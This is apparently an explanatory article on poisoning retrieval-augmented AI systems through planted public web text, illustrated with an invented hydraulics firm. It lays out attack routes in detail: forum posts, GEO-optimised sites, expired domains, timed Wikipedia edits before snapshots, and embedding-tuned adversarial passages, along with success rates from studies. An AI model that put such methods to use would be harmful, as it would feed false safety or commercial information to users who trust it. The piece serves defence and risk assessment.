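# Poisoning of RAG knowledge bases through public web data that resembles an organisation's own corpus

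## How a retrieval-augmented system comes to hold public text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that dates from 2020, a language model answers a question using passages that a search program fetches from a store of documents, called the knowledge base. Without retrieval, the model has only its training data, which stops at some date and leaves out an organisation's private files. It may well produce a fluent but wrong answer if asked about later events or private information. With RAG, the organisation puts the missing facts in the knowledge base and can change them without retraining the model.

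Whoever runs the system decides what goes into the knowledge base, and many operators mix their own files with text from outside. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, give Wikipedia, Reddit and other websites as examples of public text, and a hospital's patient records and staff notes as examples of private text. This mixture creates a security problem because an attacker can publish a false page where the system will collect it (a planted page), without entering the organisation's network. The system may then repeat the falsehood to the organisation's own staff.

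### Why organisations add public text

Take an invented company, Keldmoor, that makes hydraulic presses. Its service technicians log in to a support assistant, which answers from a knowledge base of 140,000 chunks. A chunk is a short piece of a document that the system stores and retrieves as a unit. Internal files supply 40,000 of them. The other 100,000 come from standards pages, supplier manuals, encyclopedia articles and forum threads. (These figures are invented, like every other figure about Keldmoor.)

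It is especially important that the assistant gives the right maximum working pressure for the A40 accumulator. An accumulator is a vessel that stores hydraulic fluid under pressure, and Keldmoor buys the A40 from a supplier. The right answer, which is also invented, is 210 bar. A technician who gets a higher number from the assistant could overcharge the vessel and burst it.

Keldmoor has a decent reason for holding each kind of public text. Outside bodies write and revise the pressure-equipment standards. The supplier also revises its manuals, and Keldmoor's staff may not notice for months. Forum threads record faults that no manual mentions. Other organisations want research or news. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) mentions knowledge bases built from news articles, financial documents and COVID-19 publications. An Amazon Web Services (AWS) community post, *Web to wisdom*,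 recommended AWS's web connector for bringing in current information from company blogs, news sites and social media feeds.

For the A40 question, though, the public text is partly redundant, because Keldmoor's service manual and the supplier's manual both give the limit. Adding the supplier's manual keeps the answer current if the supplier lowers the limit. It also means that the system may now answer a safety question from an outside page instead of an internal one.

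### From web page to answer

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a RAG system into two phases, ingestion and serving. Ingestion happens when a document enters the store, perhaps months before anyone asks about it, and serving happens each time a user asks a question. The supplier's web page on the A40 goes through both phases.

First, a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links, collects the page. According to the guide to AWS's *Web Crawler*, the customer enters up to ten starting addresses. By default, the crawler follows links from them to a depth of two and takes at most 100 links per page. It can also download attachments such as PDFs. The first run collects everything in scope, and later runs pick up whatever the site's owners have added, changed or deleted.

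Those defaults allow up to 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 pages per starting address, or about 101,000 for ten. Real crawls will usually fetch far fewer, since many links repeat and the default scope keeps the crawler to the same host and path. Still, an employee who approves ten addresses has approved many pages that nobody at the company will read. The crawler in a related Amazon product also fetches documents that a page links to, even when they are on a different domain, according to AWS's *Use a web crawler as a data source*. AWS requires customers to crawl only their own pages or pages they are authorised to crawl, but that rule protects the website's owner and has no bearing on whether the text is true.

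Next, software extracts the text of the A40 page and discards most of the layout, so the text that reaches the knowledge base can differ from what a visitor sees on the screen. AWS notes one harmless case, in which its crawler runs a page's scripts but does not simulate clicks, so it misses links that appear only when a visitor opens a menu.

The system then splits the text into chunks. AWS's default, according to *How content chunking works for knowledge bases*, is about 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with splits falling between sentences. OpenAI's default, according to its developer guide *Retrieval*, is 800 tokens, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 400. If the A40 page runs to 3,000 tokens, AWS's default yields about ten chunks. OpenAI's yields seven, and most sentences appear in two of them.

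Chunking can split a false passage on a planted page. Hu and colleagues found that this weakens many attacks that had looked strong in simpler tests. But chunking also removes context. For example, a chunk from a forum thread can begin just after the line where the poster admits to guessing.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the last step of ingestion, the system writes the embeddings to an index and, in Amazon's case, keeps a link from each chunk to its source document.

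Serving starts when a technician types the question. The same kind of model turns the question into an embedding, and the retriever, the component that does the ranking, compares it with every chunk. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write retrieval as a single rule. With cosine similarity as the score, it becomes:

$$R(q,\mathcal{D})=\operatorname{Top}_k\Big(\{s(q,c_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\Big),\qquad s(q,c_i)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(c_i)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(c_i)\rVert}$$

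Here *q* is the question, *c<sub>i</sub>* is one of the *N* chunks in the knowledge base 𝒟, and *E* is the embedding model. The retriever computes the score *s* by multiplying the two embeddings number by number, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the embeddings' magnitudes. Texts whose embeddings point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. Top<sub>k</sub> keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores. Some systems skip the division, and some use one model for questions and another for documents, but they still keep the highest-scoring chunks.

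Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the ranking. Suppose the A40 question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and three chunks have the invented embeddings below. Each embedding is a vector of length 1, so dividing by length changes nothing.

| Chunk | Origin | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The A40's maximum working pressure is 210 bar. | Supplier manual (public) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
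| Do not charge the A40 above 210 bar. | Service manual (internal) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.77 + 0.17 = 0.94 |
| Repaint the press frame every five years. | Maintenance plan (internal) | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 |

With *k* = 2, the system passes on the first two chunks and drops the third. The public chunk ranks first here, and nothing in the formula could have prevented this, because the formula compares only the meanings of the question and the chunk. It doesn't account for who wrote the chunk, when they wrote it, or whether Keldmoor has any reason to rely on them.

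A chunk can be retrieved without repeating the question's words. OpenAI ranks three sentences against a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence about the first lunar landing shares no words with the question but scores 65%, while one about eating a moon cake has the largest word overlap and scores 28%. Many systems add a keyword score, which changes the order somewhat but, like the similarity score, doesn't depend on where the text came from.

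The number *k* is small. Amazon's managed service returns up to five chunks by default, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*, and OpenAI's returns ten. If Keldmoor uses five, its model answers from five chunks out of 140,000, so a planted page only needs to supply one of the five chunks retrieved for one question.

Many systems add a reranker, a second and slower model that reorders the retrieved chunks by how well they answer the question. The system then pastes the chunks it keeps into the prompt. In the basic template that Hu and colleagues give, the prompt is a numbered list of passages followed by the question, with no label showing where each passage came from. The language model writes its answer from this prompt. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of single-document poisoning, notes that the operator controls the retriever, the model and the system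 prompt (the standing instructions to the model), but the knowledge base may take in content from editors, indexers and third parties upstream.

### Stored text and live search

Some assistants also search the web when a user asks a question. Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for such systems, distinguishes between indexed and remote sources. It ingests indexed sources in advance. It queries remote sources, such as Bing for current web results, at question time and never stores their content. Results from both go through the same scoring, merging and reranking, so a live web result can displace a stored internal chunk, just as a stored public chunk can.

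For a defender, a stored index and live search differ mainly in timing. With a stored index, Keldmoor can inspect text before any technician sees an answer based on it, and can search the index afterwards to find what went wrong. But the stored copy stays in use after the original is deleted, until the next crawl detects the deletion. If someone plants a false page on Monday and the crawler copies it on Tuesday, the system can still use it in answers after the site's owner deletes it on Wednesday. Live search drops the page as soon as the search engine does, but it gives Keldmoor no chance to check the text first.

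### Poisoned stores, poisoned training and injected instructions

Arzanipour and colleagues formally define poisoning of a RAG system as adding crafted documents to its knowledge base. Under their definition, the attack succeeds if the retriever returns at least one of those documents for the question the attacker is targeting. Zou and colleagues also require the retrieved text to lead the model to the attacker's answer. This stricter definition is more useful for Keldmoor, since a false chunk does no harm if the model disregards it. The looser definition is still useful because a chunk must reach the top-k to have any effect.

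An attacker who poisons training data corrupts the text from which a developer trains a model, which damages the model itself. Zou and colleagues point out that this is hard to do to a model trained and released by a large technology company. A planted page, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged. The false answer depends on a chunk in the index, so removing that chunk removes the cause.

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It overlaps with poisoning because a planted page can carry either a false statement or an instruction. In ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, the entry *RAG Poisoning* covers both false or misleading information and malicious instructions. Another entry, *Retrieval Content Crafting*, adds that text written to be retrieved can stand alone or be combined with an injection.

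For the A40, a false statement would be a page that gives the limit as 260 bar. A hidden instruction would be text, perhaps invisible to human visitors, that tells the model how to treat the other passages. The instruction would look out of place in a manual, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms. The false limit looks like any other number, and a model that repeats it is answering from the passages, as its operator intended. A good injection filter therefore deals with only part of the problem, arguably the easier part. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that injection detectors and better-behaved models can help once a harmful passage reaches the model, but don't keep it out of the store.

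The 2026 list of top risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation, has separate entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A planted page with a false number could reasonably go under either of the last two, so a team that splits the list among its members may find that nobody is responsible for it.

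### What the attacker can do

Keldmoor is concerned about an attacker who can publish text on the web but cannot log in to the assistant, read the knowledge base, or change the model, the retriever or the system prompt. Tran and colleagues call this insert-only access and consider it realistic for knowledge bases that draw on public sites. This definition excludes a dishonest employee, who could put a false document directly into the internal files.

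Published attacks differ in what else the attacker can do and know. Zou and colleagues let the attacker choose the target questions but not query the model, and they test attackers with and without knowledge of the retriever. Hu and colleagues' attacker cannot query any part of the system and does not know how it splits documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026) allows one added document per target question. *MIRAGE* (2025) is the strictest, because its attacker can add only one document in total and does not know even the topics users ask about.

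The strict versions are probably little comfort to Keldmoor. Anyone who knows the trade can guess that technicians ask about the pressure limit of a common accumulator. The attacker also knows more about the store than "cannot read the knowledge base" suggests. Arzanipour and colleagues distinguish attackers with no prior knowledge from informed ones, who know part of the store's contents. Five-sevenths of Keldmoor's chunks come from pages that anyone can open, so an attacker who identifies those pages is already well informed. The login prevents an attacker from using the system to see what it refers to, but the attacker can still read public documentation about the system. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* lists both as ways to identify the pages.

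For a defender, the weak point in this research is that nearly all of it assumes the system will index the poisoned text. The experiments measure what happens after that. *ToxicRAG* acknowledges this assumption and treats whether a real deployment grants such write access as outside its scope. At Keldmoor, anyone who can change a page its crawler visits has that access.

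## Listing the public sources and who can change them

Keldmoor needs a source register, a table with one row for each public source its crawler visits. Each row records who can edit the source, how soon anyone reviews a change, how often Keldmoor collects the source, and which questions it answers.

### Building the register

The index is a better starting point than the list of addresses that an employee approved, because the crawler also follows links to pages that aren't on that list. If each chunk keeps a link to its source document, Keldmoor can count the chunks from each website. To fill in the last column, it can run a few hundred of its technicians' old questions through the retriever and note which websites' chunks reach the top five.

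Here are four rows of the result. Apart from the details about Wikipedia, everything in them is invented.

| Source | Chunks | Who can change it | Who reviews changes, and when | How often Keldmoor collects it | Questions it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body's website | 12,000 | The body's web staff | A committee, before publication | Monthly | Which test or inspection rule applies |
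| Accumulator supplier's website | 38,000 | The supplier's staff and its web contractor | An engineer, before publication (manuals only) | Weekly | Pressure limits and spare parts, including the A40's |
| Wikipedia snapshot | 20,000 | Anyone | Volunteers, after publication, usually within a day | Twice a month | What a component is and how it works |
| Hydraulics forum | 30,000 | Anyone with a free account | A moderator, after a complaint | Daily | Fault symptoms, and also the A40's pressure limit |

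The forum row should worry Keldmoor most. The company added the forum for its fault reports, but the threads also mention the A40, so the system retrieves forum chunks for the pressure question too. Keldmoor would have missed this if it had filled in the last column from memory with its reason for collecting each source.

Some outside text also arrives through internal files. MITRE's entry on malicious prompts that enter through public-facing applications lists email, shared documents and service-desk tickets as possible channels. The entry is about injected instructions, but a false pressure limit could arrive the same way. If Keldmoor indexes tickets that customers type into a web form, those tickets need their own row, even though they are stored on the company's server.

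### Openly edited pages

In August 2026, vandals edited Sam Altman's Wikipedia article to say that the OpenAI chief executive had died, and Google's search and knowledge panel repeated the claim. Google and Wikipedia then corrected it, according to *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined 18 months of edits to the English Wikipedia and estimated that editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. But these figures cover only edits that somebody eventually reversed, and a plausible falsehood can last much longer. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) cite the "Zhemao hoaxes", hundreds of fake articles about Russian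 history that a single editor wrote for the Chinese Wikipedia and that went undiscovered for over a decade. A false A40 limit of 260 bar instead of 210 is more like these hoaxes than the false death, because few readers would know it was wrong.

### Forum posts and comments

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech focused their main experiment on short comments on sites such as Reddit. They tested deep-research agents, which answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. They asked three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, and 17–23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where users write the content. The same few pages kept appearing for different questions on a topic, including one YouTube video that appeared for 11 questions about comparing products.

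For each topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that a system retrieved most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business before the system saw the text. They posted nothing on the real web.

| System | Runs in which the search returned the altered page | Reports that cited it | Reports that named the invented product | Reports that named it, out of runs where the page came back |
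|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports citing the planted text, but in the detailed results that range belongs to the last column. Across all runs, between a fifth and somewhat over a third of reports named the product, which is still a lot for 13 words on one page. The effect persisted when the researchers added about 130 words to the end of whole Reddit threads. The addition made up less than 4% of what the systems retrieved, but 30–53% of the exposed runs still named the product.

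The attack's success varied a lot by topic. With an invented roadside-assistance service, it succeeded in at least two-thirds of exposed runs on two of the three systems. With an invented cryptocurrency, its success rate never exceeded 30%. It had no effect for weight-loss supplements, because the searches never returned the chosen page.

The simulation harmed nobody, but people are attempting the same manipulation on Reddit. After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said they were already dealing with such posts. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that r/biohackers banned discussion of peptides because sellers' fake posts had become overwhelming, and that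 some firms sell Reddit placements specifically to change AI answers. Neither source measures what happened to people who read those answers.

### New websites built to be found

An attacker can also build a new website and write it so that AI systems will retrieve and cite it. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO). It can take very little work. In February 2026 a journalist put a made-up post on a personal website and chatbots repeated it, an episode that readers discussed under Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. (The post probably worked through live search, in spite of that title.)

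The security company Lasso Security ran a more systematic test, which its researcher Eliya Saban described in a June 2026 interview, CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface*. Her team built an ordinary-looking health website with one false claim, that science supports colloidal silver as a treatment. The site contained no hidden text and no instructions to the model. The team tried 17 GEO techniques and five combinations of them on five models, and used another model to judge whether each answer promoted the claim. Four of the five models promoted it under at least one technique. Against one model, the best single technique worked in 92% of runs and the best pair in 98%, even though the search engine had also returned ten legitimate sources.

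Those two percentages are the best results against one model, so they aren't typical. The team also held the retrieval process constant, so the experiment mostly measured what a model does with a page after retrieval. Saban knew of no confirmed case of anyone using the method to spread health disinformation. The nearest real example she gave was Microsoft's February 2026 finding that 31 companies had used about 50 hidden prompts to tell AI assistants to recommend them. That is prompt injection, which works differently from this method.

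Lasso also found that models were more likely to promote the claim when a few other pages repeated it, which weakens the common advice to compare the answers of several AI tools. An academic quoted in Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) gives investors this advice. Comparing helps only to the extent that the tools retrieve different pages, and Zhang and colleagues found 37 user-written pages that both STORM and Co-STORM kept retrieving. A Keldmoor technician who checks the assistant against a public chatbot may get 260 bar from both because both retrieved the same forum thread.

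The false report of Donald Trump's death in June 2026 involved both a forum and a news-like site. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that posts absurd claims to mislead AI systems, wrote that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. A site called WKNA 49 published the story as news. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, then displayed an answer saying that Trump had died on June 7. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited the WKNA 49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* instead gives Reddit as the source. The incident database's version fits the citations better and is more worrying for a defender, because it means the joke had an apparent news source by the time Search Assist repeated it.

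DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. Nobody seems to have counted how many people saw the false answer. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) classes the event as an incident with reputational and public-interest harm, but doesn't describe anyone acting on the false answer.

A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the group because it was "clearly satire" (*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026). Reddit does moderate heavily, and said recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day. But moderators enforce a site's rules, and a false statement may well comply with them. An entry such as "a moderator reviews posts" in the register's review column therefore shouldn't count as a check on whether the posts are true.

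A new site is less of a threat to Keldmoor's stored index than to live search, because the crawler doesn't cover the whole web. The site enters the index if an employee approves it, or if an approved page links to it and the crawler follows links to other domains. For example, a post on an approved forum could link to a "mirror" of the A40 manual.

### Lapsed domains and public datasets

If the owner of a domain name stops renewing it, anyone can register the name, and old links will lead to the new owner's pages. Suppose a competitor buys one of Keldmoor's valve suppliers and lets the supplier's old domain lapse. Keldmoor's crawler will keep visiting the address, and whoever registers the name next can serve the crawler a different manual.

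In split-view poisoning, a term coined by Carlini and colleagues, a listed web address later serves different content from what the person who listed it saw. They studied it in datasets for training image models. Many of these datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images again. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, 0.71% were on expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the list, or about 40,000 images. New lists had the same weakness. COYO-700M took almost a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

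The researchers bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and logged the visitors. They counted over 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

One false chunk may be enough to change a RAG system's answer, whereas an attacker on a training set has to poison a certain percentage of the data. Keldmoor therefore needs to know whether any listed domain has lapsed or changed owners, even if it supplies only a few chunks.

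The second attack in the 2023 study, frontrunning, is an edit timed just before a snapshot. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site, so dataset builders use its official snapshots. Snapshots of the English edition started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software went through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues used earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. An attacker who edited the article just before that time could get false text into the snapshot, even if an editor reverted the change soon afterwards. The researchers made no edits, but conservatively estimated that this would work for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They thought bans and rate limits would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

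A little arithmetic shows why timing matters. Suppose a false edit stays up for a time *S*, and Keldmoor collects the page at regular intervals of length *T*, with *S* shorter than *T*. If the attacker picks the moment at random, then

$$P(\text{collected})=\frac{S}{T},\qquad \text{expected time in the index}=\frac{S}{T}\times T=S.$$

The chance is about 0.7% if *S* = 2.5 hours, the average review time that Carlini and colleagues give for English Wikipedia, and *T* = 365 hours, or half a month. Collecting more often catches more false edits but clears each of them sooner, so the interval does not change the expected time for untimed edits. An attacker who knows the schedule can get the edit collected almost every time, and it then stays in the index for the whole interval *T*. An edit that lasted ten minutes on June 1 could therefore be in Keldmoor's answers until June 20. The worst case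 is a source that Keldmoor collects rarely and on predictable dates, which is how its register lists Wikipedia.

This was the situation in 2022 and 2023, and dataset maintainers have since made changes. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader detect whether an image has changed. The most popular download program now has an option to check them. But the study also lists three datasets released after its first version, none of which had hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikimedia shuffle the order of its snapshots or add a waiting period, but they don't report that it did either. Keldmoor shouldn't assume that a dataset is safe because it is well known.

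### How attackers learn what a system indexes

To use any of these routes, an attacker has to know which sources the system reads. MITRE's entry lists public documentation and the system's own answers as places to look. MITRE grades this technique "Demonstrated" and others, such as jailbreaking, "Realized".

DuckDuckGo's help page says that Search Assist draws its answers from crawling the web and always links to one or two sources so that users can read further. The same links would let an attacker see which pages the system tends to use for a topic. Zhang and colleagues couldn't observe what Google's Gemini Deep Research retrieved, but they could read the citations in its reports. They found 102 user-written pages that were cited for more than one question on the same topic, with at least one such page for each of the 11 topics. Citations from OpenAI's equivalent product revealed far less,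 with only three user-written pages among 748 citations.

However, citations don't identify every source a model uses. In Lasso's tests, models sometimes promoted the false claim without citing the website it came from. Attackers and defenders who rely on citations will therefore miss some sources. Keldmoor should fill in its register from the retriever's log, which lists every chunk the model received.

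Keldmoor can keep showing citations to technicians, who need them to check answers, because outsiders can't log in. The company has less control over what others publish. For example, a software vendor might name the supplier manuals in a success story about the assistant. MITRE's entry doesn't mention another leak, which is that website owners can see who visits. When Carlini and colleagues logged visits to the domains they had bought, 77% of the traffic carried the identifying text of a single download program. The owner of any site that Keldmoor crawls could likewise recognise its crawler in the server log and work out its schedule.

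### How far evidence from public AI search carries over

Most of the evidence above comes from systems that search the open web, while Keldmoor's assistant searches a store of 140,000 chunks. The evidence applies better to some steps of an attack than to others.

Getting retrieved is the step that differs most. On the open web, a search engine decides whether the planted text comes back at all, and in the Cornell study no report named an invented product unless the search engine had returned the planted text. Zhang and colleagues point out that the typical RAG system has known sources and limited write access, which makes planting text harder. That is true of the standards body's pages but not of the forum. Once a forum post is in Keldmoor's index, it is a candidate for every question, and no search engine ranks it lower if the site has a poor reputation. It still has to outrank the other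 chunks. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* gives some idea of how much this competition reduces the attack's success. About 80% of queries returned the attacker's answer in its controlled tests of search agents, but nearly one in four did when the collection held over 100,000 clean documents. The larger collection is the closest match to Keldmoor's in size, though an agent that searches repeatedly has more chances to find a planted page than a retriever that searches once.

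Results about what a model does with a false passage should carry over better, since in both cases the model reads retrieved text and writes an answer. But they depend heavily on the product. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found in August that chatbots did surprisingly well against false narratives, while AI summaries in search engines did worse. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, and Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to. A year earlier, an audit by the company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about news at nearly double the previous year's rate, according to AFP's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). Keldmoor can't take a rate from any of these tests, so it has to test its own model.

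The A40 question may be harder for a model than propaganda. Saban thought that Lasso's models rejected the silver claim partly because of their training. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about colloidal silver and nothing about the A40, so the model would have no background knowledge that contradicts 260 bar. It could catch the error only if a chunk with the correct figure, from the service manual or the supplier's manual, also reached the top five.

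Keldmoor is a less attractive target than a public search engine. Supplement sellers want to reach as many buyers as possible, and the members of r/poisonai wanted an audience. MITRE also grades RAG poisoning as "Demonstrated" rather than "Realized". But a public system has millions of users who may notice a mistake. The website Futurism reported the rabies answer, and DuckDuckGo corrected it. If Keldmoor's assistant gives the wrong pressure for the A40, only the technician who asked will see the answer, and they may not notice the mistake because they didn't know the limit.

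## Judging how closely public text resembles the organisation's own

An attacker who has never seen Keldmoor's knowledge base has to use public text to guess what it contains when writing a page for it. MITRE includes this step in ATLAS. Adversaries may collect datasets that the victim uses, or ones "representative of the data used by the victim organization", and a companion entry covers public models that resemble the victim's. The attacker can use either as a surrogate, a stand-in for the collection or model they can't see.

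MITRE doesn't define "representative", and public text can resemble a private store in at least three ways. It can be the same text, because the organisation has copied a regulation or a manual into its files. It can cover the same subject in the same vocabulary, as a company's website and job advertisements do. Or an embedding model can place it close to the organisation's text and its users' questions, whoever wrote it. The supplier's A40 manual resembles Keldmoor's store in all three ways. A rival's brochure about accumulators shares only the subject and probably the region of embedding space. Gibberish can lie close to a technician's question in embedding space without any resemblance a person would recognise.

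It matters which kind of resemblance an attacker needs. Keldmoor can't hide the supplier's manual, but it can decide what to publish about itself.

### Shared documents

A private store may consist largely of public documents. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (Chong, 2026) describes a working RAG system at United Nations University that answers questions about personnel, procurement and travel. Three of its eight documents are on the open web: the UN's staff rules, a UN agency's procurement manual, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. These total 377 pages. The five internal guides have 5 to 48 pages each, so public text makes up at least 65% of the pages.

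Someone who has the same documents knows the store's exact wording and which questions it can be used to answer. They can write a false version of a document that changes only one number, such as the A40's pressure limit.

Chong also names the system's embedding model and gives its chunk length. ATLAS describes attackers searching for this kind of publication by a target's employees. Publishing these details probably does little harm here, since the paper describes a fixed set of eight documents and no crawler, which leaves an outsider no obvious way to add another. Keldmoor runs a crawler, so it should weigh the risk more carefully before an engineer presents the same details about its system at a conference.

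Shared documents help the defender too. The correct version is already in the store, where it competes with the false one for a place in the top five. MITRE notes that if the attacker has to download the documents from the victim's own website, the victim gets some information about who took them. Keldmoor could look for bulk downloads of its own manuals, though it can't see who downloads the supplier's.

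### Shared subject and vocabulary

Even if the supplier kept its manual behind a login, Keldmoor's website would still name its presses, a job advertisement for a technician might list the equipment they service, and a company filing might name the main suppliers. An outsider could work out from these that Keldmoor's technicians work on A40 accumulators, and then easily guess their questions, even though none of the sources gives a pressure limit.

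Product names are probably the most useful thing an attacker can learn this way. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026), a study of farming advice, compared 900 questions with the documents that answer them. It used Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Questions and their answers had very few words in common, with an average overlap score of only 0.044. The score was slightly higher for safety questions (0.055) than for farmers' questions (0.034), but the search results differed far more. Embedding search scored 97% on the safety questions, which used exact chemical codes and variety names. It found the right document among the first ten results for only 9.3% of the farmers' questions, which described symptoms such as yellowing leaves. A few exact names seem to have made most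 of the difference. The supplier prints one exact name, "A40", on a public page.

Internal names should make an organisation's text harder to imitate, because an outsider can't use a code they have never seen. *X-SYNTH* (2026) gives an example from sales records. An email asked a seller to "Create FZ for PO". Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model at the time, followed the rest of the thread but couldn't identify FZ as a document, a system or a step in a process, and concluded that there was nothing to file. FZ stood for "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for registering a new business opportunity. A second system inferred this from 47 of the seller's earlier interactions, which an outside attacker wouldn't have.

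It is unclear how much this protects a store. General-purpose embedding models cover internal acronyms and code names poorly, according to *RAGSmith* (2025), which is one reason companies add keyword search. If Keldmoor used embeddings alone, its model might largely ignore an unfamiliar code and rank chunks by the rest of the question, which public text can match. If it added keyword search, the code would favour internal chunks. Neither effect is reliable for the A40, because technicians call it by the supplier's name.

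### Nearby embeddings

An attacker can also try to match the embeddings of questions directly. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this could work without any resemblance in subject. Software chose the words of each short passage so that its embedding was close to those of many questions. The passages made no sense to a human reader.

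The team tuned 50 of these passages on a public set of general-knowledge questions, then added them to collections on other subjects. At least one reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection of 57,000 passages, and for 69.6% in a collection of 8,600 argumentative passages. The attacker knew nothing about the target's documents.

The attack depended on knowing the target's embedding model, however. When Zhong and colleagues tried the passages on a closely related model, the passages reached the top 20 for under 0.5% of questions. They failed completely on models from other families, and keyword search never returned them. Contriever, the model behind the headline figures, was also unusually vulnerable. In tests on the original question set, one passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of questions with Contriever and for at most 1% with each of four other models.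 *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) largely reproduced the main results and confirmed that the passages didn't transfer between models.

The size of the collection also matters. Zhong and colleagues attacked ANCE, one of those four models, in a collection of 2.6 million passages, and a single planted passage reached the top 20 for 1% of questions. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, ran the same method against ANCE with only 10,000 passages, and a single planted passage reached the top 20 for about two-thirds of questions. The two teams used somewhat different settings, but the smaller collection presumably explains much of the gap. Keldmoor has 140,000 chunks, which is between the two, so a success rate from a collection of millions could make its store look safer than it is.

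Later work has weakened the other reassuring results from 2023:

- **Other embedding models.** *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) found that tuned passages transferred mainly within a family of models, but transferred well there if the attacker knew which subject to target. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) carried its attack over to three OpenAI embedding models, with some loss of success.
- **Keyword search.** The attack in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) transferred very well to keyword search, because its passages contained important words from the questions. Keyword search had resisted one kind of gibberish, and that says little about an ordinary page that mentions the A40. (The same paper found that its passages lost much of their effect on a different collection, so the easy transfer across subjects in 2023 may not be typical either.)
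- **Commercial models.** *TROPT* (2026) attacked an OpenAI embedding model that customers can use only through its programming interface. With ten passages per attack, it succeeded for 72–76% of the targeted questions on that model and an open one.

The last result matters most for Keldmoor. If the company rents its embedding model from a large provider, the attacker can rent the same one and doesn't need a surrogate.

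A defender who tests with a weak surrogate can also substantially underestimate how easy the target is to attack, according to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026). Keldmoor has its real retriever, so it should test with that instead.

Embedding models disagree a lot about ordinary text. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, gave three of them the same 5,000 documents and 100 questions, and any two models agreed on only 43–54% of the top 50 results. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared 19 models and found that most pairs returned almost entirely different top-ten chunks on two collections. A page written with one model in mind may still rank highly with others, because models probably disagree most about moderately relevant documents. A page that answers the exact question should score well with nearly all of them,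 and the next experiment supports this.

### An attack that starts from a public document

*MIRAGE*, which appeared at the security conference CCS in November 2026, combines all three kinds of resemblance. The attacker cannot see the system or its users' questions, but has one legitimate public document and some public models. A language model lists the document's claims, invents questions that readers might ask about them, and writes a false version in the same style. The software then revises that version using feedback from a surrogate retriever and a surrogate language model.

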